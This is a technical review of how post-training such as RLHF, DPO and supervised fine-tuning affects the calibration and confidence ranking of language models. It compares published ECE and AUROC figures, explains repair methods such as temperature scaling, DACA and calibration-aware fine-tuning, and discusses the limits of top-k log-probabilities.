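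The base model had an ECE of 0.007, which is nearly perfect. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. The second plot is labeled "ppo", short for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

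The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the change in calibration.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the subset used in the plots, so readers can't calculate how precise the two figures are. Post-training usually has several steps, and the two plots don't show which of them worsened calibration. They also cover only single-letter answers, not free-form ones. OpenAI reports no measure of discrimination, and a low ECE isn't a substitute, since a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero by this method.

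Counting all four options also usually gives a smaller ECE than the more common method of counting only the option the model chose. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.9, splits the other 0.1 evenly among the remaining options, and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.10 when only the chosen option is counted and 0.05 when all four are.

| Options | Probability | Share correct | Gap |
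|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen one | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| The other three | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

The top-option ECE is 0.10. The ECE over all four options, for the same model and answers, is 1/4 × 0.100 + 3/4 × 0.033 = 0.05. GPT-4's ECEs of 0.007 and 0.074 can be compared with each other, but not with top-option results from other studies.

### How training for reward sharpens probabilities

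RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ q)

Here q is the reference model's distribution over answers and p is the new model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) when answers come from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

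He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, use a known solution to this problem:

p*(answer) = q(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best distribution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest (zero) when p equals p*.

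Suppose the reference model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward for the first is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the first option by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, which raises them from 1.5 to 11.1 and changes the probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.08. This shift reflects no new information about the question. If the first option is right on 60% of such questions, the reference model was calibrated and the trained model is overconfident by 32 percentage points.

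An accurate reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't tell which of these questions are the exceptions, so the first option earns 0.6 on average and the second earns 0.4. With β at 0.1, this difference of 0.2 again multiplies the odds by exp(2) and raises the probability of the first option to 0.92. With no penalty, the best policy is to always choose the first option. The loss for predicting text, by contrast, is lowest when that probability is 0.6, so Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for the calibration of base models doesn't extend to models trained for reward.

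The formula describes training that reaches its optimum. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's rewards or its β, and RLHF usually rewards whole replies, not the answer letters on a multiple-choice exam. Sharpening is a likely explanation for the change in the second plot, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it explains all of it.

### Anthropic's single temperature

The year before, Kadavath and colleagues had briefly tested the calibration of models that Anthropic trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models were miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The researchers attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

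The formula for p* helps explain when one temperature is enough. If an option's reward rises in proportion to its log-probability in the reference model, training raises every probability to the same power and rescales, as a lower temperature does. With a power of 2.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 2.5 restores them. But the reward can also be higher for an option that was less likely under the reference model. If the second option's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the same 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.17 and 0.83. No temperature can undo that, because temperature never changes which option is most likely.

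He and colleagues later tried the same temperature on Llama-2-Chat 70B. Over the 57 subjects of MMLU, the average top-option ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.112. In professional law it fell from 0.313 to 0.077. But it rose in 15 subjects, in most of which the model was already fairly well calibrated. In jurisprudence it rose from 0.072 to 0.235, presumably because flattening the probabilities made the model underconfident. A fixed temperature is a reasonable first attempt for an overconfident model, but a user with labeled answers should check it on each kind of question.

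### Which step does the damage?

In their main experiment, He and colleagues compared Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the chat models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used seven multiple-choice tasks, ranging from MMLU to judging whether a film review is positive. Every chat model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. Adding five solved examples to the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration, especially for the large ones, but hardly changed the chat models' calibration.

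To explain the difference, He and colleagues split the probability of a letter into two parts:

P(letter) = P(reply starts with a letter) × P(this letter, if the reply starts with one)

A base model might start its reply with an answer letter only 30% of the time, with B getting 80% of the probability it gives to letters. The probability of B is then 0.24, and the model looks badly underconfident. Solved examples in the prompt raise the probability of starting with a letter to nearly 1 without changing B's share, so the probability of B becomes a sensible 0.8. Post-training also raises the probability of starting with a letter, but it increases B's share too, say to 0.95, and the model becomes overconfident.

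They then looked at separate training steps in models with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, raised confidence on MMLU, and reinforcement learning with PPO raised it further. Both increases occurred whether or not accuracy improved. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, whichever dataset their developers had used.

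A small controlled experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the overconfidence comes from training the model on which answer to give, rather than on the answer format. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)". In one version, the training loss counted only the opening bracket, so the model learned the format and nothing about which answer to give. Without any solved examples, its accuracy and calibration on MMLU were close to those of the base model with five examples. Two other versions, one trained on the letter alone and one on both the bracket and the letter, were overconfident on MMLU. They present this only as a proof of concept, because free-form text has no such bracket to separate the format from the answer.

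*Know When You're Wrong* seems to contradict the finding about supervised fine-tuning. It further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, in three ways on the same data from seven benchmark tasks. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

| Further training | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
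|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | not given here |

The DPO model's ECE was also lower than the starting model's, because its accuracy rose. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibration and the best ranking, whereas in the Llama tests it had made models overconfident. This is probably because the Qwen model trained on the same tasks it was tested on. On familiar tasks, the loss penalizes a model for being more confident than its success rate justifies. He et al. tested on MMLU after training on something else, so this correction did not apply. The Qwen model had also gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the result is better evidence that supervised training can undo miscalibration than that reinforcement learning caused it.

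For free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over meanings instead of exact wordings. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, even models with fewer than a billion parameters. Whether the answer was a few words or a full sentence made little difference. They also found that post-training can make models poorly calibrated on these answers, so the problem isn't limited to multiple-choice answers.

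### Measurements on newer models

Developers have published little to replace OpenAI's plots. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cited the GPT-4 report as their evidence that post-training harms calibration. But independent researchers have measured the calibration of open models, because they can run both the base and the post-trained versions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once with the chat format that marks the turns of a conversation. The last column shows how often the post-trained model was wrong in the chat format.

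| Model | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE, plain prompt | Post-trained ECE, chat format | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

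Calibration got worse in all six pairs. Post-training caused most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), adding 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027.

The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, like OpenAI's, but the numbers fit the top-option method. A model that always gave its choice a probability of 1 and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.21 if all four options were counted and 0.42 if only the top one was. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42. Its Brier score of 0.416 also fits the top-option method. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemma's calibration is almost six times as bad as GPT-4's.

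On that reading, the error rate is the ECE a model would have if it were certain of every answer. Both Gemma models have an ECE at or close to their error rate, so their probabilities are almost useless for predicting how often they are right. The two Llama models have an ECE only about half their error rate. How much post-training harms calibration evidently depends a good deal on how a developer does it.

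*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that leaves more room for overconfidence. Calibration was worse after post-training for all seven models. Gemma 3 27B's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.45, with almost no change in accuracy.

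P(True) is also less well calibrated after post-training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each MMLU option in turn, the average ECE of P(True) was 0.096 for the base models and 0.288 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. Part of the problem is what they call "ownership bias". The post-trained models gave an answer a P(True) that was 0.158 higher on average when the conversation presented it as their own reply than when the user supplied it. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 0.076.

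Some studies found little or no damage to calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared multimodal models, which process images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning on nine datasets and found no consistent change in calibration. Fine-tuning covers more than preference training, so this result doesn't directly contradict the studies that found damage. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on practice material for the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

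GPT-4's small gap helps anyone using it on such questions, but it isn't strong evidence that training preserved its calibration. A model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 percentage points on average, even if it assigns 100% probability to every answer. As models improve, their ECE on an old benchmark will tend to shrink for this reason alone, so a fair test needs questions that the model often gets wrong.

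### Does the ranking survive?

Sharpening a model's probabilities can worsen its calibration without affecting discrimination. On two-option questions, for example, raising the probabilities to a power of 2.5 makes a calibrated model overconfident but doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how well the ranking holds up in practice. They gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, with two versions of the prompt and almost 600,000 prompts in total. The confidence score was the probability of the letter the model wrote. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. These are averages for some of them:

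| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate models usually had a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral had very different AUROCs despite being about equally accurate. Calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.21), though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. AUROC also varied by dataset. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the average AUROC was only 0.579, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.777.

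Plaut and colleagues also showed how to use such a score even when it isn't calibrated. They gave a model 1 point for a right answer, took away 2 for a wrong one, and gave 0 if it declined to answer. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 2/3. For a calibrated model, the threshold could be 2/3. An overconfident model gives many wrong answers a higher probability than that, so the researchers chose each model's threshold using 20 labeled questions. This worked almost as well as using half of the dataset. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Mistral 7B's rose from −29.4 to −1.5, which is still slightly worse than declining every question.

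Other results are consistent with this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Google's PaLM 2 on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, and 0.85 for GPT-4o on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, which require short free-form answers.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but doesn't erase it. They tested no base models, so they couldn't measure how much of the ranking was lost. Some loss is unavoidable when probabilities become so extreme that they tie. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. A correction fitted to labeled data kept GPT-4o's ECE at or below 0.048 on every benchmark tested, so the remaining differences were still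 useful.

For reasoning models, the type of post-training can determine whether confidence ranks finished attempts correctly. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns from a stronger model's assessment of it. Confidence separated good attempts from bad ones best after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores of good and bad finished attempts overlapped more, though confidence was useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early. After on-policy distillation, higher confidence went with worse attempts, so keeping only the most confident ones made the final answers worse. Such differences may be one reason confidence filtering helped some of the models that Fu and colleagues tested and hurt others.

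## Restoring calibration after preference training

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can correct an overconfident model, but they need answers marked right or wrong. Marking answers to medical or mathematical questions takes an expert's time, whereas unlabeled questions accumulate as people use the model. Some researchers therefore use the base model's confidence in place of labels. Others train the post-trained model further on questions with known answers, which can change how its answers rank by confidence as well as how confident it is overall.

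### The base model's confidence as a target

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, propose a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It finds one temperature for a post-trained model:

1. Give the same unlabeled multiple-choice questions to the base model and the post-trained model, and record the probability of each option.
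2. Discard every question on which the two models choose different options.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Use that temperature for all new questions.

If the base model assigns a probability of 0.70 to its choice on a two-option question and the post-trained model assigns 0.95 to the same choice, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the post-trained model's probability to 0.70.

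The second step matters because the base model's confidence applies to the base model's answer. When both models choose the same option, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 questions and are right on 52 of those. On the other 20, the base model is right 5 times and the post-trained model 12 times, so overall accuracy is 57% for the base model and 64% for the post-trained model. If the post-trained model copied the confidence of a perfectly calibrated base model on every question, its average confidence would be 0.57, which is 7 points too low because of the 7 additional questions it gets right when the models disagree.

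Disagreements also push the temperature up. Suppose the post-trained model gives option B a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.3. With two options, no temperature can bring the post-trained model's favorite below 0.5, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state that this happens with any number of options whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, but it doesn't always hold with more than two. If the post-trained probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 and the base model's are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the best temperature is only about 1.04. Still, when Luo and colleagues fitted one chat model's temperature on disagreements alone, it kept rising, and fitting it on all the questions left the model underconfident.

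### How well DACA works

On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, using that subject's small validation set. The last column shows ordinary temperature scaling, fitted using the correct answers to the same questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with DACA | ECE with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% |
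| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% |

DACA did better than the labels for three of the four models. A likely reason is that a label gives only the correct option for a question, while the base model gives a whole distribution over the options, which is less noisy when there are few questions.

Some of the remaining 8% or 9% is probably noise too. MMLU has about 246 test questions per subject. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time and 200 of its answers fall evenly into five bins, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 points between confidence and accuracy. On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, DACA cut the ECE of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 19.8% to 3.5%, and calibrating with labels cut it to 3.6%.

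DACA can also borrow a base model from another company. GPT-4o has no public base model, so Luo and colleagues tried three small ones on MedMCQA, where GPT-4o's ECE was 21.23%:

| Base model | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE with DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |

This is a large improvement, but the remaining error is about twice that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the same questions. One possible cause is that agreement with a much stronger model is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a small base model assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of its answers to 100 questions and is right on 60. GPT-4o agrees with 58 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Both models are then right on 94% of the 62 questions where they agree, but DACA would still use 0.6 as the target and lower GPT-4o's confidence too far.

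### Free-form answers and long reasoning

For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues applied DACA to P(True), keeping only the answers on which both models gave the same Yes or No verdict. On TruthfulQA, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, skip the temperature altogether. They give the post-trained model's answer to its base model and use the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. On MMLU, this gave a lower ECE than DACA for all three models they tested (0.039 against 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example). On free-form questions, it helped a great deal on TriviaQA but left large errors on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the ECE of the model's own average token probability, then that of the base model's:

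| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.031 | 0.453 / 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.112 | 0.556 / 0.316 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.027 | 0.440 / 0.230 |

So a base model's average token probability is not a safe target for every set of questions. A temperature fitted to labels did much better on Natural Questions, where its ECE was between 0.046 and 0.130, but it transferred poorly between datasets.

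Reasoning models are a harder case. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used base models to score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models. When the base models scored the whole response, the average AUROC for each reasoning model was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. When they scored the final answer without the reasoning, it was between 0.46 and 0.51, close to chance. Zollo and colleagues suggest this happens because long chains of reasoning are too unlike the base model's training text, and because the reasoning model can solve problems its base model can't. They didn't fit a DACA temperature, but scores that rank answers this badly would be a poor target for fitting one.

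### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models trained with DPO and one trained with RLHF, each on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and the school science dataset OpenBookQA.

The first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model to predict the letter of the correct option. Despite the name, the published results use a version without a calibration term, because adding one made little difference.

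The second method, regularized CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, but adds a calibration term. In each round, it sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability and calculates the share of right answers in each bin. It then penalizes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and a target distribution whose top probability equals that share. If the model's highest option probabilities in the top bin average 0.95 but only 70% of its answers there are right, the penalty pulls those probabilities toward 0.70.

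These are the results on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets. Each cell gives the top-option ECE and the accuracy:

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (DPO) | 0.195, 62% | 0.113, 62% | 0.024, 64% | 0.090, 83% |
| Olmo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156, 62% | 0.067, 62% | 0.054, 66% | 0.099, 85% |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201, 63% | 0.080, 63% | 0.065, 65% | 0.098, 83% |
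| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.142, 43% | 0.060, 43% | 0.038, 45% | 0.047, 60% |

CFT's advantage in the table depends partly on which ECE one uses. CFT did best when the ECE covered only the chosen option, but temperature scaling did better for all four models when it covered every option (0.034 against CFT's 0.058 for the Llama model).

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) did not undo the preference training. On a dataset of preferred and rejected replies, the Llama model gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 73% of pairs before CFT and 75% after.

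The improvement in calibration also carried over to ARC-Challenge, which the models had not trained on. CFT cut Mistral's ECE there from 0.132 to 0.042 and Olmo's from 0.133 to 0.023, though temperature scaling was slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. The large accuracy gains from regularized CFT did not carry over. On ARC-Challenge, the Llama model was right 80% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning, compared with 78% before. Its gains on the other questions seem to be specific to those datasets.

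### Is there a limit on having both accuracy and calibration?

Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE of regularized CFT with a theory of two regimes. They define a target as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model that is no more accurate than the target is in the "calibratable" regime, where its ECE can fall to zero without loss of accuracy. A more accurate model is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where its ECE must be above zero because otherwise it would be the target.

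The theory also bounds the error. Xiao and colleagues measure how far a model's option probabilities are from the target's, and prove that the all-option ECE can't exceed this distance. They also prove that for any accuracy there is some model with

distance ≤ 2 × |target accuracy − model accuracy|

If the target is 60%, at least one model with 50% accuracy has a distance of at most 0.20, so its ECE is also at most 0.20. Other models with that accuracy may exceed this bound, and Xiao and colleagues regard those that do as badly trained and easy to improve.

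The argument for a limit is weaker than it looks. The two bounds on the distance assume that a model can assign any probabilities. Such a model could keep its usual answers and give each one a probability equal to its overall accuracy, like the constant score of 0.6 for the ten invented answers. Its top-option ECE would then be zero at any accuracy above chance, so there would be no threshold to cross. The regimes can describe what a particular kind of training reaches, but they don't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict. Xiao and colleagues say that the target changes as models and training methods improve, and nobody can calculate it in advance.

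The experiments show that training for accuracy or calibration alone can sacrifice the other. Training on the questions and answers without the calibration term raised accuracy to about 90% but gave poor calibration. Training on the calibration term alone brought the ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. Fitting a temperature to the more accurate model afterwards would be a useful further test, since it would leave the model's chosen answers unchanged.

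### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

*Know When You're Wrong* claims more generally that supervised fine-tuning produces calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO produce overconfidence. The reinforcement learning methods it discusses are PPO and GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. To restore calibration, the paper proposes a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, partly on the model's own successful answers, a technique called self-distillation.

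For GSM8K, the researchers sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and kept the first with the correct final answer. For TriviaQA, they sampled until an answer matched a reference. For four classification tasks, they used the original labels and scored the model by the probability of its chosen label, rescaled over the allowed labels. They also mixed right and wrong answers to teach the model to say whether its own answer was correct, which trains P(True) directly.

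| Task | AUROC before / after | ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.750 / 0.842 | 0.132 / 0.022 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.809 / 0.898 | 0.182 / 0.040 |
| GSM8K | 0.773 / 0.897 | 0.069 / 0.030 |
| TriviaQA | 0.829 / 0.908 | 0.255 / 0.050 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 0.806 / 0.879 | 0.163 / 0.034 |

These figures measure the effect of the added step itself, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* gives no figures for the base model, so we can't tell from it whether the step restored an ability that reinforcement learning had destroyed or taught the model a new one.

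Fine-tuning on GSM8K's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, presumably because their style differed from the model's own. Fine-tuning on self-distilled solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. The paper gives no calibration figures for the version without self-distillation, so it is unknown how much self-distillation contributed to the better ECE.

The practical effect was clearest in a test where the model looked up documents only when its confidence in a TriviaQA answer was below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the share of questions with lookups only from 21.5% to 30.6%. After fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.70, the model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy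 gain from doing so for all of them.

### Does maximum likelihood explain the improvement?

The theory behind the claim, like Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for base models, relies on the training loss being lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. It doesn't guarantee calibration on other data, and the researchers tested the Qwen model on the tasks it had trained on, where the theory is more likely to hold.

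Results on other tasks are less favorable. Luo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA after successive post-training steps, and Tan and colleagues did the same for Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA. The last step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check.

| After this step | Llama ECE, MedMCQA | Olmo ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.163 |
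| DPO | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.252 | 0.212 |

More than half of Llama's final error and about three-quarters of Olmo's were already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO made both models worse, as the theory predicts, and reinforcement learning then added little. Whether this step works seems to depend mainly on whether the supervised examples resemble the questions people will ask, so a developer who adds it should test it on tasks left out of the training data.

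The evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration is also mixed. Further training with either GRPO or DPO lowered Qwen3-4B's average ECE, which *Know When You're Wrong* attributes to higher accuracy. That explanation fits the GRPO result well, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but it accounts for less of the DPO result, where accuracy rose by only 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) did find the expected harm on harder questions from outside the training data. GRPO made Qwen3-8B more accurate on AIME 2024 problems but raised its calibration error, on a measure the paper calls PCE, from 0.312 to 0.362.

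Ranking is a separate problem from calibration. DPO lowered the average AUROC slightly, and on GSM8K it lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. When the score comes from a choice between Yes and No, a single temperature can't repair this because it keeps every answer in the same order. The DPO result may exaggerate the harm, because the rejected reply in each GSM8K and TriviaQA training pair was an empty string, so the model couldn't learn from those pairs which solutions are wrong. GRPO hardly changed the average AUROC. It raised the AUROC on all three tasks where the model judged its own answers, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.700 on news topics.

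Supervised fine-tuning probably improved the ranking because the labels gave the model new information about which of its own answers were wrong. Maximum likelihood alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a perfectly calibrated score can still rank answers badly.

### Repairs for people who have only an API

People who use a model through a company's API usually can't change its weights or read its hidden states, so they can't use either fine-tuning repair unless the company offers fine-tuning. Even then, they would need to supply their own loss function for regularized CFT. Rescoring answers as Tan and colleagues do requires the matching base model, which companies with closed models rarely release.

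DACA can still be used for multiple-choice questions if the service returns the probabilities of all the options. The user runs a small open base model on the same questions, fits the temperature, and applies it to the service's probabilities. The GPT-4o results show that this can work. A user with labels can fit a temperature or Platt scaling to the returned probabilities without a base model.

Zollo and colleagues propose a way to restore calibration that needs neither labels nor a base model. The user asks the model a few hundred questions twice each and records whether the two answers agree. Isotonic regression then maps the first answer's confidence score to the rate of agreement. If 50 first answers have a length-normalized probability near 0.95 and 35 of them agree with the second answer, the corrected confidence is 0.70. Once this mapping is fitted, the model has to answer each new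 question only once.

They tested this with nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| The same, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier on another model's reading of the answer | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |

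The correction greatly improved calibration but not the ranking. The classifier in the third row learns to predict agreement from the hidden states of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-it, as that model processes the question and answer. The classifier requires no log-probabilities from the service, and it ranked answers somewhat better.

Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, so a model that repeats the same misconception will look reliable. The correction can also fail on new kinds of question. When Zollo and colleagues transferred it between two mathematics benchmarks, the corrected token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected ones. A classifier trained on the reasoning model's own hidden states, which API users usually can't access, had a lower error of 0.095.

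## What a top-k list of log-probabilities leaves out

A service usually returns log-probabilities for only the k most likely tokens at each position, so anyone who corrects or combines them has only those values to use. OpenAI returns at most 20, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. How much the missing values matter depends on the score being calculated.

| Score | Values it needs at each position | Effect of a top-k list |
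|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, length-normalized probability | The written token | None, if the service always returns that token's value |
| Answer letters, P(True) | Every option | None, if every option is in the list |
| DeepConf's confidence, logit gap | The 20 likeliest tokens | None at k = 20, but a shorter list is not enough |
| Token entropy | The whole vocabulary | The result is too low |
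| Likelihood of an answer that the model did not write | Each token of that answer | Often impossible to calculate |

The condition in the first row holds for vLLM. Shapiro and colleagues note that it returns the written token's log-probability even when that token is not among the k most likely, so sequence likelihood is the same at k = 1 as with the full vocabulary.

### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the model gave to tokens outside the list:

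ε = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k)

The missing mass is the total probability of the tokens outside the top k. A caller can calculate it at every position by subtracting the sum of the returned probabilities from 1, because those probabilities are normalized over the whole vocabulary. In a k = 5 example from the documentation of *logprobe*, a program that checks log-probability data, the tokens "Hello", "Hi", "Hey", "Greetings" and "Good" have probabilities of 0.607, 0.135, 0.030, 0.017 and 0.008. They add up to 0.797, so the missing mass is 0.203.

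Longer lists usually leave out much less of the probability. Shapiro and colleagues measured how much of it the top tokens held in 12 language models. The most likely token held 57–65%, depending on the model. The top five held 88–98%, the top ten 93–99%, and the top 20 held 95–99.7%.

The missing mass varies widely between positions, which these overall shares don't show. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens that Mistral Small 3.1 generated at a temperature of 1. With ten candidates per position, the median missing mass was below 0.0001. Most positions therefore lose almost nothing, and a minority account for most of the loss. In a *logprobe* test of GPT-2 with k = 5, the average missing mass was 30%, and two of the nine positions lost more than half of their mass.

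The missing mass also depends on the kind of text. With k = 20, it averaged 1.15% in a piece of creative writing by GPT-4o mini. Even with k = 5, it was only 0.10% in the same model's answer to a factual question and almost zero in its program code.

### How far off the entropy can be

A small missing mass can hide a lot of entropy if it covers many tokens. Suppose 5% of the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 unseen tokens. Each has a probability of 0.0000005, and together they add

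0.05 × log₂(100,000 / 0.05) = 0.05 × 20.9 = 1.05 bits

to the entropy. That is slightly more than the entropy of a coin toss, from tokens that each have a one in two million chance of appearing.

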